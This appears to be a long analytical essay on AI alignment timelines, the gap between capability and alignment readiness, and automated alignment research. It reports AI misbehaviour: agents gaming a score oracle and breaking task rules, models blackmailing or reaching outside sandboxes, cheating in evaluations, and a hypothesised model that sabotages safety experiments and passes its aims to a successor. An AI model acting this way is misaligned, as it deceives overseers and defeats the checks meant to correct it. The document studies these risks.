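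Given what people now know, an unbiased forecaster's date for alignment should probably slip by about a year per year while the field keeps growing, and by more if that growth stops. The uncertainty about difficulty is too wide for a normal distribution, under which the expected time remaining would shrink as the years passed.

### Why real dates slip

Real forecasters may be biased as well. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy. They argued that people usually predict how long a project will take by thinking through its parts, when they should ask how long similar projects have taken. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but with ten independent problems that each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. Planners who add time for delays usually add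 too little, because they stay too close to their original estimate. Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate the time needed even when they will be penalised for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect by asking 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days, but those who finished before the records ended took an average of 55.5. Fewer than 30% finished by their predicted date. They predicted an average of 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

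In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when researchers asked people to connect their past experience to the new prediction. Without that instruction, people tended to blame earlier delays on outside events that wouldn't happen again.

This kind of bias makes projects late, but it doesn't make them recede. If the true wait is always 55.5/33.9 times the forecast, the forecast date slips by about 0.4 days per day, and the project still gets closer. For the date to slip by a full day per day, either the forecasters would have to become less optimistic as the true wait shrank, so that their forecast wait stayed the same, or the work itself would have to grow. So a steady planning fallacy could explain why NIF was late, but not, on its own, why the American demonstration plant went from 22 years away to 35.

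A lack of resources held back both the American fusion plant and OpenAI's alignment team, and it can explain a delay of any length. If the work stops, its completion date moves back a year each year, and the date can move back faster if the government or company cuts the budget.

The work can also grow because researchers discover subproblems only when they reach them. Hubinger thinks this is likely in alignment. The deceptive models developers have found so far were easy to catch, but he expects later ones to be harder to catch. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance that training AI systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods would lead to catastrophe. He still considers this the most worrying possibility, because developers had done little of that training by late 2025. Cotton-Barratt points out that a single subquestion can contain nearly all of a problem's difficulty, so solving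 the others may hardly bring the solution closer.

But subproblems can also disappear. In 2022 many researchers worried that human values were too complicated for anyone to specify to an AI. Dearnaley thinks large language models have largely removed this concern, because they learn a great deal about human values from text. Getting them to act on those values is a separate problem. An unbiased forecaster would allow for subproblems both appearing and disappearing, and would move the date back only if more new ones appeared than expected.

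### What would tell the explanations apart

A single slipping date is very weak evidence of bias. Someone who used the normal distribution in 2022 would have given alignment a 17% chance of still being unsolved in 2047. Others could reasonably call that forecast wrong only if alignment were still unsolved around 2057, when the forecast chance of that would have been about 2%. Bias can be tested much sooner with many forecasts, because about half of an unbiased forecaster's median dates should turn out too early and half too late. The students whom Buehler and colleagues studied clearly failed this test. Alignment researchers have published so few dates, for such different milestones, that nobody can test them this way yet.

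The kind of date people give also matters. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. A forecaster who reported only the most likely year would usually look too optimistic, even if they were unbiased. Ord writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". To judge whether alignment forecasts are biased, people need the whole probability distribution.

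If the planning fallacy is to blame, experienced outsiders should give later dates than insiders and be closer to the truth. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* describes this as a common finding and recommends asking such outsiders. The test is imperfect because observers in one of Buehler and colleagues' experiments overestimated how long other people would take. Outsiders also have few similar projects to draw on. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no useful history, and alignment is at least as unusual. They suggested comparing overruns instead, because very different projects may run late by similar proportions.

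To test for missing resources, forecasters could measure the remaining work in person-years or computing power. If that amount falls as expected while the calendar date slips, the problem is funding. They could also check whether planners stated their conditions in advance. An explanation given only after a missed date is weak evidence, because biased planners tend to blame outside events. The fusion planners of 1976 published the budgets their dates required, and OpenAI announced its pledge of computing power along with its deadline, so missing resources are a more credible explanation in both cases.

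If subproblems are why the date recedes, the estimated work should grow even when the resources arrive. Researchers could keep a dated list of the problems they think remain, with a guess at the effort each needs, and see whether the list gets longer. Wentworth's yearly plans come closest to such a list, though they cover one person's approach. A list for the whole field would be more useful than another survey about dates.

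### How distance feels

Researchers' own sense of how far they have to go may not help a forecaster much. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Yudkowsky has argued from cases like this that an important technology can still seem decades away to the people building it when it is only a few years off, because researchers who don't know how to solve a problem are confused and frustrated either way. People who are hopeful about alignment have used this argument against pessimists, saying that if researchers feel equally lost thirty years and one year before success, their despair doesn't show that success is far off.

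This is what happens with a constant hazard rate, where nothing visible changes until someone finds the answer. But the argument doesn't show that success is near, because a problem that really is fifty years away feels the same. And we remember the Wright brothers because they succeeded. The argument is a good reason to spread a forecast over more years, including some early ones, but not to move the whole forecast earlier.

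It also works less well when people can measure their progress. In 1969, fusion physicists could see from the triple product that they were nowhere near a power plant. Alignment researchers have no such measure, so they have less reason to trust their sense of how far they have to go, whether they are hopeful or not.

Still, alignment readiness probably can't arrive entirely without warning, because people have to know that the methods work. Dearnaley expects a long final stage in which researchers know roughly what to do but have to keep reducing the chance of failure through slow, careful work. Boiler inspectors accounted for about two thirds of his estimate for steam engine safety. Even if someone has the crucial idea next year, testing it could take much longer than the two years between Wright's gloomy forecast and his first flight.

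## Is the gap between capability and readiness widening?

Whether alignment methods arrive in time also depends on how quickly AI capability grows. Researchers have better measures of capability than of alignment, and most of the capability measures are rising quickly.

### How fast capability is rising

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, so it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks, and times them. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

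A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours, since models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. It also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

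Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published for METR in November 2026. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

An exponential curve fitted the growth in time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, but growth has also sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. At the historical rate, time horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year, and at the latest rate they grow tenfold. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also estimated tenfold annual growth,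 but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising faster too. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into this index, so it can still compare models when any single test has become too easy for them. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, so at 14 points a year the top score would have been about 168 by November. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported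 a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, about five months ahead of that pace.

One likely cause is that AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

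### Harder to measure, and perhaps overstated

Measuring capability is also getting harder as models improve. METR warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable estimates for time horizons above 16 hours. In February 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Longer tasks help, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

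Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. By November the figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though METR measured it on different tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong forum user ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

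A more serious concern is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Most have clear instructions and answers a computer can check, which also makes the tasks easy to train on. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may not be general. METR has begun to test judgement as well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

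*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. Extrapolating from the benchmarks suggests that in September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the longer figure is a reconstruction from Epoch's index and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But the two figures would still be far apart even after a large correction.

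If dangerous abilities develop as slowly as skill at messy office work, alignment researchers have more time than METR's trend suggests. But some of those abilities will probably develop faster. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, so developers can train models to hack much as they train them to program.

### The case that the gap is widening

Barak, the OpenAI researcher who expects dangerous tendencies to show up while people can still correct them, nevertheless thinks alignment is improving too slowly. He drew the graphs in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) from intuition, not data. The first shows capability rising exponentially and perhaps starting to bend upward, and the second shows alignment rising too. Barak thinks more capable models are better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow the written specifications for their behaviour.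 But he judges the improvement "not sufficient to match the higher stakes" that come with greater capability. Models are still sometimes dishonest, they cheat, and people can trick them into misbehaving. He also wants researchers to study systems with vast numbers of agents, not just single conversations.

Barak's fourth graph concerns society, which he thinks isn't getting ready for AI at all. Governments have not prepared for more capable hacking and biology models, or for economic disruption. This lack of preparation also affects alignment, because a country with weak computer security needs better-behaved models than a country that could withstand an attack.

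Hubinger gave a different reason for concern in November 2025. He considered current models quite well aligned and didn't suspect them of being secretly misaligned. But he worried that the hard parts, overseeing systems smarter than people and training models to pursue long-term goals, had barely come up yet. Training for long-term goals could favour models that seek power and resources, since both are useful for almost any goal.

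Hubinger also thinks a misaligned model could do lasting damage without being able to take over. If developers use it to help design its successor, it could quietly pass its own aims on to the successor and leave the takeover to a more capable system. It might only have to sabotage a few safety experiments. If so, a failure would matter earlier than the capability graphs suggest. METR's findings about Anthropic make this more pressing than it was a year ago, since AI now does more of the research.

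A field can make progress every year and still be far too late. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant wrote that the trend in alignment was positive and that the field was quite a bit closer to a solution than ten years earlier. Another replied that both could be true while the trends pointed to alignment in 200 years and superintelligence in 14. At a steady pace, researchers would then have done 7% of the work when superintelligence arrived in 2037, and would finish in 2223. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from data, and the person who gave them noted that the next ten years needn't be as slow as the last.

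### The case that it is not

Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety work because he thought the field no longer needed him, disagreed with Hubinger, arguing that the evidence has mostly been encouraging. Many early writers on AI risk expected an intelligent machine to pursue some goal ruthlessly and to pass through the human range of intelligence in moments. Instead, models learned from human writing, behave more or less like people, and have spent years in that range. He expects this to continue because training starts from a model that already has a detailed concept of goodness, and further training would have to change it a great deal to make it ruthless.

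He can also point out that some fixes have been simple, such as the extra training that stopped Anthropic's models from resorting to blackmail. Developers can now shape much of a model's behaviour by training it on a written set of principles, with far less human feedback than they once needed. If such fixes keep working, alignment may need much less effort than the capability trend suggests.

Garriga-Alonso's most important argument is that people don't have to check a superintelligence directly if they have an aligned model slightly less capable than it. Each aligned model can help align the next, as in a proof by induction. The difficulty of each step then depends on the capability gap between neighbouring models, so the gap between the latest model and its human developers could keep growing without making any single step harder.

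Barak's third graph somewhat supports this. If alignment depended on people reading what models produce, it should have stopped improving once people could no longer review that output. Barak thinks developers have arguably passed that point, and alignment is still improving. He thinks this is because models haven't shown much scheming or collusion, so developers can use one model to monitor another. He calls this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety so far. The continued improvement counts against the pessimists, many of whom expected progress to stall at this point.

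It also depends on models not scheming. Barak warns that models already understand their own situation so well that, if they did start to scheme, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment. This condition looks somewhat less secure than when he wrote in March. AISI has since found that misbehaving agents are becoming harder to catch, and Vaid has found that cheating can spread between agents even with an AI reviewer. Neither result shows that models can no longer monitor one another. In 2025, Hubinger agreed that supervision by earlier models was the main hope and might well work, but said Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems.

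### Safer actions, more misbehaviour

Part of the disagreement is over what to count. Suppose AI systems take a million actions in a year and misbehave in one out of every 1,000. That makes 1,000 cases of misbehaviour. The next year, developers halve the rate to one in 2,000, but people use the systems four times as much. Now there are 2,000 cases in four million actions. With p for the rate of misbehaviour and N for the number of actions,

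total misbehaviour = p × N

so halving p while quadrupling N doubles the total. If this continued for three years, each action would be eight times safer and the total would be eight times larger. An optimist could publish a graph of the rate and a pessimist a graph of the total, and both would be accurate.

Growth of this size is plausible. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and more efficient models can do more work with the same chips.

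Which graph matters more depends on the harm. If a misbehaving agent wastes an hour of someone's time, the rate is a reasonable guide. The benefits have probably grown along with the number of actions, so people are getting more for each hour they lose. For a catastrophe the total matters more, because one may be enough. If actions are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

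P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

If one action in 100 million causes a catastrophe and systems take 10 million actions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. If developers halve the rate but the number of actions quadruples, that chance rises to about 18%. To keep it from rising, they would have to cut the rate by a factor of four, matching the growth in actions.

### Why nobody has measured the gap

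Hubinger supported his view by saying that capability was growing smoothly but exponentially, so the difference between each model and the next kept getting larger. A researcher who had worked on the Epoch index asked what units he was using. METR's horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours but linearly when measured in doublings, and the Epoch index also rises roughly linearly. Hubinger answered that METR's results still seemed meaningful to him, and pointed out that AI companies' revenue was also growing exponentially.

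Whether a gap exists at all can depend on the choice of units. In the made-up example below, a model's time horizon doubles each year while its score on an alignment test rises by one point.

| Year | Horizon in hours | Horizon in doublings | Alignment score | Gap using hours | Gap using doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
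| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The models are the same in the last two columns. Subtracting an alignment score from a number of hours or doublings is meaningless, but readers may be tempted to do it when both are plotted as lines on one graph.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that even capability alone lacks a proper scale. A benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but unlike one degree on a thermometer, which is always the same difference in temperature, one more point might mean a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold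 increases.

Alignment measures have the same fault. The rate at which Anthropic's models reached outside their sandbox fell from 39% to 3.1%, a drop of 36 percentage points or a twelvefold improvement. If the next model scored 0.3%, the rate would fall by only about 3 percentage points, but that would be another tenfold reduction. Estimates of progress across the whole field also vary widely. In the 2023 discussion, the more hopeful participant thought alignment was 50–70% solved, while the other thought researchers hadn't yet done 10% of the work. The more hopeful participant then withdrew a claim that supported much of the 50–70% estimate.

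Fusion physicists can use the triple product to measure both what a machine achieves and what a power plant needs, but alignment researchers have no formula for how good their methods must be for a system of a given capability. So the claim that the gap is widening is a judgement about how quickly the requirement is rising. Barak's judgement is well informed and well reasoned, but nobody has measured the two lines on his graphs in the same unit.

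### What people can compare

Some narrower comparisons, such as counts of serious incidents, do use the same unit for capability and readiness. Better alignment should lower the count, while greater capability and wider use should raise it. To interpret the count, people would need to know how much the systems were used and keep the same definition of an incident from year to year. Otherwise, a rise could just mean that companies had started looking harder for incidents. A low count would be more reassuring about everyday harm than about AI takeover.

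People can also compare a system's reliability with the reliability its job requires. The discussion at *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, gives an example. A model that succeeds at half of its 16-hour tasks is extremely useful to a researcher who checks the results and discards the failures. It would be a disaster for a company that sends the results straight to customers, which needs a success rate of somewhere between 95% and 99.9%. METR doesn't report time horizons at 99% reliability. That would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

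The same comparison works for misbehaviour. Suppose a bank will let an agent move money only if it oversteps its instructions in fewer than one task in 10,000. The best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs, 80 times that limit. Gray Swan chose scenarios that gave models a chance to cheat, so the rate in ordinary banking would probably be lower, and the bank would have to test agents on its own tasks. It could repeat the test with each new model to see whether the shortfall was shrinking. If it then gave the agents larger sums to manage, it would have to set a stricter limit, and the shortfall could grow even while the agents improved. Tracking the shortfall over time would be a way to measure what Barak's second graph shows.

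The gap is also commonly measured in time. Testers have to finish checking one model before the next replaces it, or they will always be describing systems that people have stopped using. METR says a time horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should need only about a day, but equipment breaks, and several people have to review any run in which the model may have cheated. When METR updated its list on 8 May 2026, it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April.

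According to Epoch, twelve models set a new record on its index between the end of 2024 and June 2026. The average wait for a new record fell from 65 days for the first six to 41 days for the last six. METR's two-week evaluation still fits into 41 days, so by this measure testers haven't fallen behind, though they have less time to spare. But the evaluation only covers what a model can do. Finding out whether a model would misbehave when it mattered could take much longer, especially if it behaves differently in tests. Developers could publish how many days their alignment checks take, along with how many days pass before they release a more capable model.

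## Could AI systems do the missing research?

The predicted dates for solving alignment might stop slipping because the models that make alignment urgent can also work on it. A model that isn't yet dangerous can run alignment experiments, while a half-built tokamak can't help its engineers finish it. If this speeds up the research enough, alignment will be solved much sooner than people would forecast from the pace of human research so far.

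### Leike's argument

In 2023, Jan Leike based OpenAI's four-year goal on the idea that AI systems could do the missing research, and he still believes it. His plan in *Alignment is not solved* is for his team to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, check its work while they can still follow it, and then let it work on aligning superintelligence.

He expects the automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which would let his team adapt its safeguards along the way. The handover is the risky part, because the model will eventually produce research that the team can't follow. From then on, the team will be relying on trust it built while it could still check the model's work.

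As evidence, Leike cites how much of the team's work Claude took over in 2025. At the start of the year, people wrote most of the research code by hand, and by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard jobs, such as training and testing models, mostly by itself. It did most of the transcript reading and carried out the automated audits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

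In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the smaller team with the tools would get as much done as the full team without them, the tools raise each person's output by about 11–33%. That is a useful gain, but a small one given that the model writes nearly all the code, so writing code was evidently not what held the team back most.

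### How much of the research AI does now

AI's share has grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude is partly rating its own work. It also covers all the company's research, not just alignment.

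Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

The best outside evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and guesses that AI accounts for about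 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI can't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

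If AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, and AI is speeding up only the methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

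speed of research = √(labour × computing power)

so with the same computing power, effective labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough to double progress. Even that is a long way from the 11–33% implied by the managers' poll a year ago.

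### AI systems that did alignment research

In two experiments at Anthropic, Claude carried out alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision. The agents had to find ways for a small model to teach a larger one which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent had its own sandbox and a rough research direction. It proposed ideas, ran experiments, and posted its findings to a forum that the other agents could read. The researchers withheld the correct answers, so the agents submitted predictions and got back only a score for performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures progress on this problem.

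Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. This comparison favors the agents, since they worked a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the people only tuned existing ones. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, but another promising one failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that its own set-up caused this.

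The agents also cheated in ways the team had not expected. They could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the programming questions, they ran the code instead of working through the two models as they were supposed to. The team tried to close these loopholes, but the agents found new ones.

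Anthropic reported a broader experiment in August 2026. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. For each fault, they searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model, tested it on public benchmarks, and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable. Depending on the fault, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

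On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The best human method also did far better than the human average, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%. Still, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that giving the agents the humans' ideas at the start didn't improve their results.

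The part most relevant to Leike's argument is a test in which a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Its best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and needed only about 2,000 training examples. Garriga-Alonso's hope that each aligned model can help align the next one depends on steps like this. But people already understood the faults Sonnet 5 was working on and had chosen the scores it was trying to improve. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning.

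### How much faster alignment would have to go

Faster alignment research doesn't help much if capability research speeds up equally. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would be ready in 20 years and dangerous capability would arrive in five. If AI made both kinds of research four times as fast, alignment would be ready in five years and dangerous capability would arrive in 15 months, so alignment would still be late.

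Write A and C for the time each would take at today's pace, and a and c for how many times faster each becomes. Alignment comes first only if

A/a < C/c, which is the same as a/c > A/C

In this example A/C is 4, so alignment has to gain more than four times as much speed as capability does.

| Capability speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Dangerous capability in | Readiness in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 20 years |
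| 4 times | 4 times | 15 months | 5 years |
| 2 times | 4 times | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 2 times | 8 times | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 times | 10 times | 2.5 years | 2 years |

Speeding up both fourfold would shorten the dangerous period from 15 years to three years and nine months. But developers would make as much capability progress in that time as they would otherwise have made in 15 years.

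The result depends heavily on the starting guesses. If someone thinks alignment will be ready in six years and dangerous capability will arrive in five, automation needs to speed up alignment research only slightly more than 1.2 times as much as capabilities research. Optimists about alignment therefore need automation less than people who think the remaining work is very large.

### Which field gains more

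Capability research probably has the advantage, because its scores are clearer. Agents can try thousands of variations on a training method and test whether each one improves a model's programming, without anyone having to judge the results. Leike answers that much of alignment research now has scores too. Researchers can measure supervision methods with PGR and the behaviour of current models with automated auditing. They can also test the controls around a model by having other AI systems attack them. Where there is no score, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and revising it until models can no longer easily game it.

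Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates the alignment work that AI is likely to do soon from the work it may not. He thinks agents are well suited to designing and running alignment experiments, for much the same reasons they suit capability research. Conceptual research is different because it involves working out what researchers should aim for and how they could measure it. He includes designing benchmarks in this group, and notes that it is often the hardest part of experimental work. Wen and colleagues also think the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Models did badly at this when METR tested them, so it may be slow to automate.

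A small part that stays slow can hold back everything else. If people still do a share h of the work at the old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Even if the AI is infinitely fast, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h. To go more than eight times as fast, as in the table, alignment researchers would have to hand over more than seven eighths of their work to AI. Capability researchers could double their speed by handing over a little more than half.

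Alignment may also gain more because some of its experiments need little computing power. In the August experiment, each training run took about half an hour on one chip. If alignment research depends more on labour than on computing power, extra labour speeds it up more. Cotra's formula gives labour a weight of one half, so ten times the labour makes research about 3.2 times as fast. With a weight of nine tenths, research would be almost eight times as fast. But low-compute experiments use small models, and Wen and colleagues' trial on Sonnet 4 suggests that the results don't always carry over to large ones.

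*Measuring AI R&D Automation* says existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and it proposes ways to track this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic included the allocation in the measurements it published in September, but METR hasn't verified it. This is a serious omission because the case for automation depends on how fast safety advances relative to capability, and METR's estimate covers only capability.

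### Telling progress from rubbish

John Wentworth accepts that he may have to hand some of his research to AI if time is short. But he expects people's understanding to remain the main limit, because they must be able to "distinguish slop from actual progress". He therefore plans to keep working on the foundations until very late.

So far, Wen and colleagues have understood their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike's claim that people can supervise research in their own field. But those methods came with a score, which the kind of theory Wentworth wants would lack. An expert might need months to discover that a well-written theory was empty, and agents could produce hundreds of such theories in that time. Wen and colleagues also expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people struggle to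 verify. They suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

Leike concedes that models may lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. He would let them try many things, keep the most interesting findings, and replicate those many times. A commenter on his essay explains that replication might not be enough because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another.

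Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of flaws will get past all three. But if the reviewers are copies of each other, and half of the flaws each one misses are blind spots they all share, about 10% will get past all three, and adding a hundred more copies will hardly reduce that. The commenter adds that research involves judgement calls throughout, even in writing code or choosing what to plot, so people can't pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

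Anthropic's agents did tend to propose similar ideas. The agents soon settled on a few ideas when Wen and colleagues gave them no separate directions, though assigning different directions largely fixed this. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods proposed for reducing flattery used the same published technique. Opus 4.8 also both did the research and checked it for cheating. It read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

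Experiments check a method without relying on a reviewer's judgement, because a method that doesn't work should fail whichever model runs the test. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week trial in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote and reviewed studies. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. This is encouraging for alignment work that agents can test by experiment, but less so for questions such as how a superintelligence would behave if it could take over, since nobody can safely run that experiment.

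### Deployment will not wait

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak rejects the argument that current models are already aligned well enough to do the remaining research, because he doesn't believe alignment is missing "one clever idea" that a model might find. He thinks researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and control of large groups of agents, and that developing them will take many rounds of experiments. He expects AI to help with the experiments but not to be a "magic bullet".

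He wrote this in March 2026, and experiments since then make this part of his case less discouraging than it sounds. Agents are good at repeating experiments and improving on the results, so automation should help more if alignment mostly needs patient trial and error than if it depends on a rare insight.

His other point is harder to answer. While people wait for AI to solve alignment, companies will keep using it for higher-stakes work, including capability research. In the earlier example, suppose capability research continues at today's pace, but AI starts to speed up alignment research only after w years. To finish in time, alignment research would then have to go more than

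(20 − w) / (5 − w)

times as fast. That is 4 if the speed-up starts now, 6 if it starts in two years, 8.5 in three and 16 in four.

Leike also worries about time. He thinks AI has begun to improve itself, and that its capability might then advance so quickly that little time remains to work out how to align superintelligence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is "least certain" whether anyone can solve alignment once AI fully takes over its own development, because rare faults could become more common and harder to understand until people lose control. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. On that schedule, Leike's team has about a year to make its automated researcher trustworthy while people still do much of the work.

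## What have developers promised to do if safety falls behind?

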